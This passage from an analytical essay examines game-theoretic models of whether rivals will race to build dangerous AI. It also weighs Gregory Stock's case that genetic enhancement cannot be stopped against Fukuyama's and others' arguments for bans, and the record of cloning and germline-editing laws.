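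If *I* is 1, π is one half and *D* is 10, each state prefers to be first when the prize is worth more than 2, but should expect a loss from deploying unless the prize is worth more than 12. Tan calls the range between these values the suicide region. If *D* rises to 100, the region runs from 2 to 102, so a worse disaster only widens the range of prizes for which states deploy at an expected loss.

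The mathematics is correct, but it compares being first only with being second. It leaves out the outcome in which neither state deploys, which both would prefer throughout the suicide region. Tan justifies this omission by assuming that the race is already under way and that the rival's acceleration is "the default". He also contrasts AI with nuclear weapons, where a worse war does deter a first strike. Much of this contrast comes from his assumptions about the rival, since he allows a state that waits to survive in peace in the nuclear case but assumes that the rival goes ahead in the AI case.

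In Grace's game, with *p* = 0.5 and *D* = 10, a side should build if it thinks the chance that its rival will build is above 20 percent. With *D* = 100, the threshold rises to 92 percent. The size of the disaster is therefore irrelevant only when the rival is certain to build. Unless the rival is almost certain to build, a worse disaster is a strong reason to wait.

Tan and Grace also assume that a second builder adds nothing to the danger. If two hurried projects are more dangerous than one, a side that holds back reduces the risk to itself even while its rival builds. Suppose *D* is 100 and a single builder creates a 20 percent risk. If a second builder would raise that risk above 27 percent, holding back becomes the better choice even against a rival certain to build.

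Other recent writers on AI argue that whether rivals race can depend on how far they trust each other. According to Tan's summary, Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in the RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, find that the dilemma becomes a coordination game once the harm from a misaligned AI outweighs the advantage of being first. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from the assumptions of people who want the United States to race, namely that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states care most about survival. They argue that on those assumptions a race would increase the risk of war between great powers and of losing control of the AI. They call this situation a trust dilemma.

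The companies and governments building AI are plainly racing, but this does not show that rivalry forces them to, because they would also race if they were in a coordination game and did not trust one another. Grace accepts in *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026) that they are going fast and say that they are racing. She denies only that going fast is clearly good for them, "even selfishly".

### Disagreement about the danger

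So far both sides have had the same estimate of *p*. Real governments and companies disagree about it, which gives Vinge a better reply than appealing to the size of the prize. An actor who puts *p* below 0.45 will build regardless of what the others do. Once one does, everyone who puts *p* below 0.9 does better by building too. One optimist can therefore start a race among rivals who would otherwise have been content to hold back.

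The more actors there are, the more optimistic the most optimistic of them is likely to be. Suppose that the true value of *p* is 0.6 and that each actor's estimate differs from it by a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. Each actor has about a 7 percent chance of putting *p* below 0.45. With ten actors whose errors are independent, the chance that at least one does so is about 50 percent. Nick Bostrom and colleagues named this problem the unilateralist's curse in 2016.

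Having more rivals also makes it less likely that all of them will hold back, even when everyone has the same estimate. At *p* = 0.5, a side should build if it thinks there is more than a 20 percent chance that somebody else will. If it trusts each rival to hold back with 95 percent probability, it can still hold back when there are four rivals, since the chance that at least one builds is about 19 percent. With five rivals, the chance is about 23 percent, and the side should build.

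Disagreement is worse still if every actor believes it is the careful one. Tan calls the result a saviour premium. If a government thinks its own project has a 20 percent chance of disaster and its rival's has 30 percent, it expects going first to cut the risk by 10 percentage points. With *D* = 100, that is worth 10 units, as much as the whole prize in Grace's game. The more such a government fears disaster, the more it wants to go first, so fear that is supposed to restrain both sides can push them to race. Tan finds this reasoning in public statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. These beliefs can start a race even though the companies cannot all be safer than one another.

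Grace has heard a version of this argument from friends. They say that even if racing will very probably kill everyone, there is a small chance that it won't, and in that case the whole future depends on whose values win. She replies that people with vast intelligence at their disposal would probably build similarly good futures wherever they came from, and that a side can also improve its chances by making its rival's machine safer.

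Grace tested the second reply in a spreadsheet model in which each side divides its effort between capability and safety. In one example, an unsafe AI has a 7 percent chance of causing doom, and the rival puts everything into speed. If the other side puts everything into safety, its chance of being first falls from 50 percent to zero, but the rival gets half the benefit of its safety work. Grace found that this side should still put everything into safety, because losing to a rival with a half-safe AI was better than an even chance of winning with an unsafe one. The result requires the rival to use the safety work, and her friends doubted that it would. Grace doubts that her models are very good and claims only that the right choice is not obvious.

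Actors can sometimes persuade, pay or force an optimist to stop. They also read much of the same research, so their errors are correlated and a lone outlier is less likely. Grace notes that countries with quite different cultures have often arrived at similar caution about the same technology without a formal agreement. But shared evidence can also make everyone too optimistic at once.

### How competition erodes precautions

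Vinge also used competition to argue against rules built into the machines, because he thought buyers would prefer a machine without them. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, worked out when this would happen. In their model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's machine works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

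A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If a team cuts its precautions a little, its chance of winning rises by an amount that doesn't depend on the number of rivals. The cut makes the outcome worse only if that team wins, which has probability 1/*n*. More rivals therefore reduce the expected harm from the cut but not the benefit. In equilibrium, where no team can gain by changing only its own choice, every team sets *s* to μ/(*en*), or to 1 if that figure is 1 or more.

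Armstrong and his co-authors also solved the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With full enmity (*e* = 1) and μ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams usually increases the risk, as Vinge would expect, but so does giving them more information. When teams can see one another's capabilities, the leader takes only as much care as its lead allows, so it cuts precautions sharply when a rival is close behind. Teams without this information all choose the same level of safety, either moderate or complete.

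Adding teams generally raises the risk, but it can lower it when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. In that case only weak teams take chances, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. With *e* = 0.5 and μ = 5, for instance, the risk is 3 percent for two teams and about 1.3 percent for five.

The model supports Vinge's point about rules only when a team can gain a lot of ground by dropping them. Teams keep full precautions even in a race if skill matters enough or if they dislike each other little enough. The model can't be used to test his claim that fear would stop no one, because every team in it has to build. It also assumes that a disaster is never worse than losing to the most hated rival, so no team can fear the machine more than it fears such a rival.

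### When one side is ahead

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, changed both of these assumptions. In their model, two states each choose between racing and pausing. If a racing state wins, there is a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, a figure they base on surveys of AI researchers. A state that pauses develops more slowly but safely. They set the value of a safe victory at 1 and allow the harm from a catastrophe, *C*, to be greater than 1.

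If two states are evenly matched, the winner takes everything and there is little uncertainty about the technology, the formulas predict that both states race when *C* is below about 1.6 and both pause when it is above about 8.9. Between those thresholds, each state does what it expects the other to do. If the loser instead keeps 30 percent of the value of winning, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9, so a pause is easier to sustain when the loser gets more.

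When rivals are unequal, one may pause while the other races, which never happens between equal rivals. Suppose one state would win 88 percent of the time if both took equal care, and *C* is 2. The leader prefers to pause whatever the other state does, because it will probably win anyway and wants to win safely. The laggard prefers to race, because racing against a paused leader raises its chance of winning from 12 percent to about 38 percent. Much as Vinge predicted, the state that is ahead holds back out of fear while the one behind does not. The laggard would also pause if *C* were above 3.6 and it expected the leader to pause.

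Pausing only delays superintelligence in this model, because one of the two states eventually wins even when both pause. The result therefore doesn't suggest that self-interested states would halt it for good. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that the model also gives both states the same estimate of *C* and has them choose only once. They argue that perceived *C* is rising, citing open letters, polls and the creation of government AI safety institutes. These are signs of concern, but they don't show that any government considers catastrophe several times as bad as supremacy is good. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

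### A long series of small steps

Governments in these models know they are deciding about a superhuman machine. Vinge's surprised researchers would not know this, which may be his best defence, because people are unlikely to fear a step that looks harmless.

Suppose that twenty improvements lie between present machines and superhuman ones, and that each has a 4.5 percent chance of causing disaster. The combined risk is about 60 percent. If two sides in Grace's game treated the whole series as one decision, that risk would be in the range where both can hold back. But if they decide about each improvement separately, and each offers the full prize of 10, both sides will make every improvement, because a 4.5 percent risk is far below the threshold of 45 percent.

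However, a small step usually brings a small prize. If each improvement costs and yields only a twentieth as much, while the loss from a disaster is still 10, the threshold for each step drops to about 4.3 percent. A side then does better to hold back at every step, provided that its rival does the same, so dividing a dangerous project into parts doesn't by itself make it attractive.

The argument is much stronger if the gains come early and nearly all the danger is in the last step. After nineteen profitable and harmless improvements, engineers have what looks like good evidence that the twentieth will be harmless too. If they could identify the dangerous step beforehand, they could make the first nineteen improvements and stop there.

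Precautions can weaken just as gradually. Armstrong and colleagues describe a ratchet in which each team reduces its safety slightly in response to the others, until they reach an equilibrium that may be very dangerous, though none of them intended it. By contrast, in the RAND paper *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) adds risks that accumulate over time to a model of the race and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation. Players can respond to these risks only if they can see them accumulating.

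### When rivals can retaliate

Rivals who meet repeatedly can sometimes cooperate even in a true prisoner's dilemma. Suppose Grace's arms race, with no risk of disaster (*p* = 0), is repeated indefinitely, and both sides follow a rule called a grim trigger. Each side holds back until the other builds, then builds in every round after that. A side that builds first gains 9 at once and then loses 1 in every later round.

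Let δ be the value today of one unit in the next round, a measure of patience. The later losses add up to δ/(1 − δ), so neither side gains by breaking the peace if δ/(1 − δ) is at least 9, which requires a δ of at least 0.9. If a round lasts a year, each side must value next year's payoff at 90 percent or more of this year's. If the sides notice a breach within a month and respond at once, a yearly δ of 0.9 becomes about 0.99 per round, which is more than enough. In a true prisoner's dilemma, restraint therefore depends on how quickly rivals detect a breach and how much they care about the future.

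All of this assumes that the loser can still retaliate. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* quotes the commentator Hunter Ash, who argues that superintelligence allows no mutually assured destruction, because the losing side cannot build its own machine in response once the winner has one. If a breach has a chance *w* of ending the contest for good, the patience required, δ, rises to 9/(10 − *w*). A one-in-twenty chance raises it only slightly, to 0.905, and an even chance to 0.947. If a breach were certain to end the contest, δ would have to be 1, and no side that discounts the future at all could be trusted to hold back.

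So the small steps that partly support Vinge's argument also weaken it. As long as each improvement brings only a modest lead, a rival can catch up and retaliate, and that threat can hold both sides back. It fails only near the end, when a single step might be decisive.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) combine retaliation with the risk of disaster. In their model, two firms can change their speed of development at any time, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). Safety research advances at a fixed speed *g* between those limits. While the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety research, a disaster may happen at any moment, permanently ending both firms' profits. The alternative to racing is "pacing", in which both firms advance as fast as safety research. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at the smaller rate β with its rival's.

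Two level firms that race instead of pacing gain extra growth worth (1 − *g*)(α − β). If the danger, measured as a rate of disaster over time, is lower than this, they race and permanent pacing is impossible. If it is higher than (1 − *g*)α, pacing is an equilibrium and constant racing is not. Between the two values, both are equilibria, and a firm cannot bring about the better one just by slowing down. In one example, α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, so the limits are 0.5 and 1. With the danger at 0.9, a firm with a small lead that slows while its rival keeps racing earns about 1.5 percent less than if it had raced.

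In Fudenberg and Koh's model, greater danger favours restraint, even against a rival that never slows down. A leader that pauses keeps the most advanced system closer to what safety research can handle, which reduces its own risk for a while. Pausing doesn't have this effect in Tan's model, where the danger is the same whoever deploys. Fudenberg and Koh also assume that firms care only about profit and not about other people's lives, so their conditions for restraint are hard to meet. Faster safety research and greater patience make restraint easier to sustain.

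Timing also matters, because rivals who could have held back early on may be unwilling to do so later. Once both firms are far enough ahead of safety research, they prefer to race, since they would have to wait a long time for it to catch up and would face the danger throughout.

Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that can hide their progress until they release a product. If a firm can race unseen for a period *L*, it builds a lead of (1 − *g*)*L* before its rival can respond. It is always possible that both firms race, and at moderate levels of danger they can sustain pacing only if *L* is short enough. Openness therefore helps restraint here, whereas it increased the risk in the model by Armstrong and his co-authors. Teams in that model choose only once, so they can use information about a rival only to decide how many precautions to drop. Fudenberg and Koh's firms interact repeatedly,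 so they can use it to punish a rival that starts racing, and the threat of punishment discourages racing.

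## Stock's case that genetic enhancement cannot be stopped

Rivals may hold back if they can watch and punish one another, but Gregory Stock expected genetic enhancement to spread even without rivalry between states, because parents would want it for their children. Genetic enhancement means choosing or changing genes to improve traits rather than to treat disease. Its most far-reaching form is germline editing, which changes the genes of eggs, sperm or embryos so that descendants inherit the change. Stock directed a program on medicine, technology and society at the University of California, Los Angeles, and wrote the 2002 book *Redesigning Humans: Our Inevitable Genetic Future*.

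Stock welcomed that future. In a *New York Times* review, *Deoxyribonucleic Acid Trip*, Maranto (2002) called the book an apologia for scientists and physicians who were already moving toward such work. Stock argued, often in the same passage, that governments cannot stop enhancement and that they would be wrong to try, but only the first claim resembles Vinge's.

### The steps of the argument

In *The Last Human*, the first chapter of his book, Stock (2002) claimed that people will use a technology once it is fairly cheap, thousands of laboratories can carry it out, and a sizable part of the population sees it as beneficial. He did not claim that people will do everything they can do. He then argued that enhancement will meet these conditions and that governments cannot prevent it.

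Stock started from the fact that enhancement techniques are by-products of medicine. Researchers who work on in vitro fertilization (IVF) to help infertile couples also learn to test, handle and implant embryos. Gene therapists, who had more than five hundred trials under way or in review in early 2001, learn to insert genes into cells while trying to cure patients. Stock concluded that only a blockade of molecular genetics, or a general retreat from technology like the one in *Erewhon*, could keep enhancement from becoming possible. Von Neumann had made a similar point about useful and harmful techniques. But the argument applies more to gaining the knowledge than to using it. No cancer researcher needs to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo, so a law can forbid that act without restricting the research.

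Stock also expected embryo screening to lead to editing. In *Choosing Our Children's Genetic Futures*, a 2003 interview with Technology Review, he noted that clinics had been testing IVF embryos for serious diseases such as cystic fibrosis for a decade. He thought the tests would extend to many more diseases, then to weaker risks such as a tendency to depression, and finally to temperament and personality. He saw little practical difference between discarding embryos that carry the mutation for Huntington's disease and correcting the mutation. He thought parents used to picking embryos with promising combinations of genes would soon think of creating such combinations directly.

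Screening and editing differ in practice, however, when parents want many genes at once. If they want ten particular variants, and each embryo has an even and independent chance of inheriting each one, only one embryo in 1,024 will have all ten on average. Parents would need far more embryos than a couple can produce, whereas a doctor who could reliably make ten changes would need only one. Ambitious parents would therefore have a reason to want editing, as Stock predicted. A law can still distinguish quite clearly between choosing an embryo and altering one.

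To show that parents would want enhancement, Stock pointed to what people already do, which he trusted more than what they tell pollsters. Cyclists in the 1998 Tour de France used a banned hormone that can raise endurance by 10 to 15 percent. In 1994, Americans with family incomes below $50,000 had two thirds of the country's 400,000 cosmetic operations, which insurance rarely covered. In South Korea, where many couples aborted female fetuses, about 65 percent of third-born children were boys.

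The cyclists and the surgical patients took risks with their own bodies, but parents may be more careful with a child's body. Stock himself thought that few people would accept even a moderately risky enhancement unless it was extremely beneficial and they could not get the benefit more easily. Sex selection is better evidence because it concerns children, but it doesn't alter the child who is born.

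Stock next argued that people will never agree on what to allow, because the question touches culture, religion and philosophy too deeply. According to the Center for Genetics and Society's *The Right to Design Babies*, however, most bioethicists, governments and international organisations had agreed by the end of the 1990s that inheritable changes would be wrong. The Center campaigns against such changes, so it has an interest in describing the agreement as broad. Even without consensus, individual countries could still ban these changes, since legislatures often pass laws on matters that divide their citizens, but a worldwide ban would be harder to keep.

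Stock wrote in *Redesigning Humans* that government bans "will determine not whether the technologies will be available, but where". He expected research to move abroad if one country banned it, and his example was therapeutic cloning, in which researchers clone embryos to obtain stem cells for treating disease. An attempt to ban it in the United States failed in 2002, but he told *Technology Review* that the uncertainty alone had driven a number of researchers overseas, and that Britain, Singapore and Australia had strong programmes. In *The clone wars*, an online debate with Fukuyama for *Reason* magazine in March 2002, Stock pointed out that wealthy Germans travelled to Brussels or London for embryo screening, which was a crime in Germany.

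A more recent case fits this prediction. The United States prohibits three-person IVF, which uses part of a donor's egg, but the news outlet STAT found that clinics in countries without regulation now routinely offer it to foreign patients. Emma McDonald Kennedy described STAT's investigation for the Center for Genetics and Society in November 2026.

Finally, Stock argued that once genetic enhancement succeeded, banning it would be politically impossible. About 25,000 children a year were born through IVF in the United States, and he thought a government would now struggle to ban it because so many parents would be childless without it. He believed opponents wanted to ban enhancement before it arrived because they feared that too many people would come to see it as desirable.

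This step begins only after the technology has worked, so it implies that a ban is politically possible until then. Eric Lander, a leader of the Human Genome Project, reasoned in much the same way. The Nation's *Germline Warfare* reports that he proposed an absolute ban on germline therapy, which society would have to repeal before anyone tried it. At least in the country that has it, such a ban also delays the appearance of families whose happiness with the results would make the ban unpopular.

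### Parents in place of rivals

Vinge's first premise is about an advantage over others, but most of what the parents in Stock's argument want has value even if everybody has it. A child with a low risk of heart disease is better off whether or not the neighbours' children have the same protection. Rivalry plays a smaller part in Stock's argument. He wrote that people who compete for money, status and mates will seek an advantage for themselves and their children, and that when one athlete takes a drug, the others must take it too.

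The philosopher Neil Levy gave this competitive part more weight in his 2002 review of *Redesigning Humans*. He pointed out that many enhancements bring only relative gains. Parents may want a child who is a little taller than average, but if everyone buys extra height, they have all spent a lot of money to stay in the same position. Stock's compromise was to let people choose whether to use enhancement. Levy concluded that this isn't neutral, because parents who refrain would put their children at a disadvantage.

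For such traits, parents are in a prisoner's dilemma much like Grace's arms race. But unlike states, parents in one country share a government that can restrain them all at once. Competition therefore also gives parents a reason to support a ban, since each could stop paying for extra height without putting their child at a disadvantage.

Vinge's argument also needs at least one capable actor for whom the advantage outweighs the fear. Stock could point to thousands of laboratories and potentially millions of customers, who had less to fear. Reproductive technologies, he said, can't suddenly kill large numbers of bystanders as nuclear weapons can, so society can wait for problems to appear before responding. It is therefore much easier to believe that somebody will go ahead with enhancement than with a machine that might end civilisation. But each breach of a ban would also matter less, because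 one enhanced child would change very little outside the family, whereas one superhuman machine might change everyone's life.

Like Vinge, Stock assumes that a ban binds only those who accept it, and he adds that customers can cross borders as easily as researchers. He also addresses detection, which Vinge did not discuss. Stock argues that embryo selection leaves no trace, and that if the war on drugs cannot keep people from harmful substances, governments have no hope of keeping them from beneficial ones. However, drug dealers can work in a back room, whereas germline editing needs skilled embryologists and a patient willing to go through IVF.

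The demand for enhancement comes mainly from parents, so peace between states would not remove it. But Stock's argument fails if enhancement turns out to be dangerous or useless, whereas the rivals in Vinge's argument might build a machine even if it were dangerous. Stock admitted in 2003 that nobody yet had a safe way of altering embryos or knew of a change worth the risk, though he expected both within a generation. In *Body politics*, a review subtitled "What revolution?", Fitzpatrick (2002) noted that Stock and his opponent Francis Fukuyama both took a revolution in biology for granted. Levy objected that nobody knew how most human traits develop across different environments, so enthusiasm about choosing a child's personality was premature.

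Stock appeals to rivalry between states in one argument, which applies Vinge's reasoning to medical tourism. According to Annas, Andrews and Isasi (2002), in *Protecting the Endangered Human*, Stock argued that nobody could enforce a treaty against inheritable genetic changes, because every nation would have an economic incentive to defect and capture the market.

Fukuyama himself warned in the *Reason* debate of a genetic arms race, in which China would press ahead with enhancement and the United States would feel challenged to follow. Such a race would be slower than one in software or weapons, because an enhanced child needs about twenty years to become an engineer or a soldier. A government that waited could learn a good deal about the first children before it had to decide.

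### The case that states can say no

Fukuyama, a political scientist then at Johns Hopkins University, published *Our Posthuman Future* in the same year as Stock's book. He too expected the pressure to come from parents. In Salon's (2002) summary of his argument, millions of parents trying to do their best for their children would be enough, without a Big Brother. He wanted governments to ban the cloning of children outright and regulate most other techniques, allowing treatment and restricting enhancement.

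One of his reasons was that genes interact in complicated ways, and harm from an inherited change might appear only decades later. Another was that choices that are reasonable for each family can hurt everyone, as when parents in China had 117 boys for every 100 girls. He also based human rights on a shared human nature, which he thought enhancement might split into competing kinds.

Fukuyama (2002), in *Gene Regime*, disputed the belief that none of this can be controlled, listing technologies that governments do restrict, including nuclear power, ballistic missiles and drugs that act on the brain. He admitted that regulation abroad matters, since most German pharmaceutical and biotechnology companies had moved their laboratories to less restrictive countries. But he argued that a law can be worth having even if some people break it. Every country forbids murder, and nobody thinks the law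 is pointless because murders still happen. In the same way, he argued, an American ban on cloning would be worth having even if some Americans went abroad to have themselves cloned.

The comparison with murder works when the harm grows with the number of violations. If the aim is to keep a society from dividing into the enhanced and the unenhanced, a law that prevents 95 percent of cases mostly achieves that aim. The comparison would not apply to Vinge's machine, because one violation might be enough to cause the harm.

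Fukuyama's best precedent is the set of rules on human experiments. Medicine would advance faster if doctors could deliberately infect people, yet governments forbid it and most researchers comply. After the Second World War, the Nuremberg Code required the consent of experimental subjects, but Fukuyama conceded that it had little effect on practice in many countries. The United States adopted strict federal rules only in 1974, after a series of scandals over studies that had seriously harmed their subjects. In the Tuskegee study, for example, researchers observed 399 poor black men with syphilis over forty years without telling them they had the disease and, in many cases, without treating it.

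These rules also expose a weakness in Stock's argument. He says people will want enhancement once it is safe, but nobody can show that an inherited change is safe in humans without trying it on children. Stock called the first users of such technologies well-informed volunteers who test them for everyone else. That describes the parents, but the children bear most of the risk and cannot volunteer. Rules on experiments therefore apply before the technology has been shown to be safe, when demand is still weak.

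Fukuyama said that South Korea once had 122 boys for every 100 girls, and that the ratio moved much closer to even after the government enforced its existing laws against sex selection. Stock replied that this showed a country can safely wait until a problem appears. Neither of them showed that enforcement caused the change, which might also have happened because parents wanted sons less. Sex selection was also illegal in China, where the imbalance persisted, so merely having a law achieved little in either country.

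Stock and Fukuyama disagreed less than the titles of their books suggest. In *The clone wars* Fukuyama accepted that if a technique proved safe, cheap, effective and highly desirable, governments could not stop it and probably should not try. Stock set a similar condition. They disagreed about whether enhancement would ever meet it, and about how much governments should do in the meantime.

### A treaty and a refusal

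Annas, Andrews and Isasi, three specialists in health law, agreed with Stock that a national ban alone would fail. The physicist Richard Seed had announced that he would clone human beings, and when American lawmakers threatened to stop him, he said he would open a clinic in Mexico or join a project in Japan. Annas and his colleagues concluded from such cases that a ban had to be international and drafted a treaty, the Convention on the Preservation of the Human Species.

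The draft would require every party to ban starting a pregnancy by cloning or with an embryo, egg or sperm whose genes had been intentionally altered. Each party would also have to oversee fertility clinics and laboratories that use human embryos, and none could opt out of individual articles. The ban applies to starting a pregnancy, so it doesn't require the research blockade that Stock thought necessary.

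They argued that experiments on future children would be unethical, and that no scientist or company had the right to make a decision that concerns the whole species. They also feared that altered humans might regard ordinary ones as inferior and fit for slavery or slaughter, or that ordinary humans might attack first. This last danger could arise only if there were enough altered people to form a group.

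The draft is weakest on enforcement. It would make both kinds of pregnancy international crimes and have a monitoring body denounce violators, but it leaves the details for later. The United Nations negotiations already under way covered only cloning. Nearly all of the roughly 80 countries at the first meeting, in February 2002, supported a ban on cloning children, but that agreement did not produce a treaty. The United States would accept one only if it also outlawed cloning for research, and in November 2003 a committee of the General Assembly voted 80 to 79 to suspend the talks for two years, according to the Center's *2003 CGS Report on the UN Cloning Treaty Negotiations*.

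Bill McKibben, an environmental writer, relied more on persuasion than on law. In his book *Enough* (2003), he asked people to decide that their present powers are sufficient. According to The Nation's review, McKibben thought that human life gets its meaning from limits, above all mortality, and that medicine can cure the sick without redesigning anyone. He rejected the comparison with IVF because germline engineering alters all of a person's descendants. Reason's *Enough Already*, a hostile review, quotes his claim that these are "the most anti-choice technologies anyone's ever thought of". He believed they would take liberty first from parents and then from every later generation. Stock, by contrast, defended enhancement as a matter of parental choice.

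McKibben argued that people can refuse a technology, citing China's rejection of large sailing ships in the fifteenth century, Japan's rejection of guns, and the Amish, who keep telephones out of their homes. The Nation's reviewer, though sympathetic, thought these examples would invite ridicule. Japan is a poor precedent for lasting refusal because it adopted modern weapons after Perry's visit. The Amish are a better precedent, but they live inside a larger state that defends them and uses telephones itself. Refusal of enhancement might follow the same pattern, with some communities abstaining and others not.

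### From the first case to common practice

When many laboratories can carry out a technique, it is almost always safe to predict that someone will. This had happened with germline editing by 2018, when the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins from edited embryos. But Stock's larger claims about the human future require much more than a first case.

Stock's own figures show that the use of genetic enhancement could be inevitable and still rare. IVF was legal and worked, but it accounted for less than 1 percent of American births in 2002, more than twenty years after the first such birth. In *The Last Human*, Stock answered the fear that enhancement would reduce genetic diversity by pointing out that even a million altered children a year would be less than 1 percent of the world's births. He wrote that much wider use would require either government force or a public that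 saw the technology as extraordinarily safe, reliable and desirable.

The pressure on other parents also depends on how many children are enhanced. If 1 percent were enhanced and spread evenly, a child in a class of thirty would have about a one-in-four chance of having at least one enhanced classmate. At 10 percent, the chance would be about 95 percent. Enhanced children would instead cluster in wealthy districts, so parents there would feel the pressure earlier, but most parents would feel it only after enhancement had already spread for other reasons.

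Stock's complaint about fairness supports the same conclusion. He objected that bans reserve a technology for the rich, who can travel to get it, but this can happen only if the ban stops people who cannot afford the trip. Such a ban still makes the practice less common, and it may slow the fall in price that Stock expected from wide use and competition. The ban does less if a large country allows the practice, because prices can then fall there.

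Sex selection is the strongest evidence for Stock's case, since it became common in several countries that had outlawed it. Parents needed only a cheap scan and an abortion, which ordinary clinics provided for other reasons, and many badly wanted sons. Germline editing is far more expensive and difficult. If it became as cheap as a scan and parents wanted it as much, bans would probably fail in the same way.

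### Whether calling it inevitable makes it so

Some people who expect enhancement do not welcome it. In *The Inevitability of Genetic Enhancement Technologies*, Baylis and Robert (2004) set out several ethical objections and found some persuasive, but concluded that they would not stop the technologies. They attributed this inevitability to a worldview in which humans are masters of their own evolution, and argued that recognising this worldview opens new directions for ethics.

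If they are right, showing that enhancement is wrong will not prevent it, and ethicists have to ask what else their arguments can achieve. Ethicists could examine the worldview itself. Worldviews change, so an outcome that depends on one is inevitable only while people hold it.

Fukuyama went further in *Gene Regime*, writing that pessimism about controlling technology "could become a self-fulfilling prophecy" if too many people adopted it. For example, a government might keep its ban on germline editing only as long as it expects most similar countries to keep theirs. If someone persuades it that the others will soon license clinics, it will license its own, and other governments will take that as evidence that the prediction was right. Legislators who think a law is bound to fail may also decline to pass it or fund its enforcement.

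Calling genetic enhancement inevitable can bring it about only if it was not inevitable to begin with. A government that would license clinics whatever other governments did would do so without the prediction. This is a reason not to use "inevitable" loosely, but it doesn't show that Stock's prediction was false.

Beliefs about whether technology can be controlled may also follow events more than they cause them. In Davis's *An Interview with Francis Fukuyama*, Fukuyama said that American environmental rules were once stricter than Europe's because of the toxic waste at Love Canal and the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island. Europe's rules later became the stricter ones, after regulatory failures there. Predicting that a technology cannot be stopped can even provoke opposition, and Stock himself thought his opponents were so eager to ban genetic enhancement early because they feared it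 would succeed.

There is little sign that such talk prevented governments from legislating. Fukuyama counted 24 countries that had banned reproductive cloning by November 2001, and the *Geneva Statement on Heritable Human Genome Editing* (2020) says that more than 50 nations have laws or regulations requiring restraint on heritable modification. The talk may still have made some governments less willing to enforce their laws or join a treaty, but none of these writers measured that.

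## What bans on human cloning and germline editing have achieved

Stock told Technology Review in 2003 that safe and worthwhile embryo editing would arrive within a generation, which means by some time between 2028 and 2033 if a generation is 25 to 30 years. By late 2026 editing was still too unreliable for use in pregnancy, about 70 countries prohibited that use, and only one scientist, He Jiankui, had publicly claimed births from edited embryos. But Stock expected embryo screening to come first, and American companies now sell tests that rank embryos by the height and intelligence predicted from their genes.

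### How the techniques work

Embryo screening and germline editing both start with IVF. According to Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance*, a clinician may collect 10 to 20 eggs and fertilise the mature ones, and after five or six days a few may have grown into embryos ready to implant or freeze.

To screen embryos, a laboratory reads the DNA of a few cells from each one, and the parents decide which to implant. If a mutation in a single gene causes the disease they want to avoid, the laboratory looks for that mutation. If many genes influence the trait, as with height, the laboratory counts the relevant variants and weights each by how strongly it is associated with the trait in large studies. The total is called a polygenic score.

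Laboratories usually edit an embryo by injecting an editing tool into the egg with the sperm or soon afterwards. CRISPR-Cas9, the best-known tool, cuts both strands of the DNA at a chosen sequence, and the cell then repairs the break. Several studies of human embryos found that this process caused large unintended changes, possibly even the loss of a whole chromosome (Hunt, 2026, *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies*). A newer method, base editing, changes a single letter of DNA without cutting both strands.

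In reproductive cloning, scientists put the nucleus of a body cell into an egg whose own nucleus they have removed, then implant the resulting embryo. The child would be a much younger identical twin of the person who supplied the cell. Scottish scientists produced Dolly the sheep this way in 1996, the only lamb born from 277 attempts.

### Cloning bans

Many countries had banned reproductive cloning by the time United Nations talks on a binding ban failed. In 2005 the General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration instead. Nobody has proved that a cloned child exists. The company Clonaid claimed a birth in 2002 but offered no evidence.

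Scientists have since learned to carry out the early steps of human cloning. In 2013 researchers in Oregon took stem cells from cloned human embryos, so a doctor willing to break the law could now try to start a pregnancy with such an embryo. The record with animals suggests that many attempts would fail.

The cloning bans may have stopped a few determined individuals such as Richard Seed, but they don't show whether a ban can withstand demand from millions of parents, because few people have a reason to want cloning. It offers a couple a child related to only one of them, and it doesn't improve any trait. Levy agreed with Stock that reproductive cloning distracted people from the selection and alteration of embryos.

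### What the laws on editing cover

Baylis, Darnovsky and colleagues (2020) give the fullest count of laws on germline editing in *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing*. They examined 106 countries and found relevant laws, guidelines or treaties in 96 of them. *New research shows that heritable genome editing is prohibited in most countries*, from the Center for Genetics and Society, reports that 70 countries prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo and another five prohibited it with possible exceptions. The other 31 had no clear position or no policy, and no country explicitly permitted it.

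Far fewer countries restricted laboratory research on embryos that nobody intends to implant. Among the 96 countries, 23 prohibited it (four of them with exceptions), 11 explicitly permitted it, 6 had unclear policies and 56 had none. Most governments have therefore banned using the technique to start a pregnancy but not studying it in the laboratory, as the treaty drafted by Annas and his colleagues would have done. Researchers can legally keep improving the technique, and every improvement weakens the argument that it is too dangerous to use.

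Darnovsky and Hasson, who work at the Center, presented the count as a sign that a global agreement could be within reach. But a prohibition on paper may mean little. Darnovsky, Hasson and Krahn (2021) told a critic in *Response to Levrier re* that they had classified policy texts and had not tried to predict how courts or legislatures would treat them.

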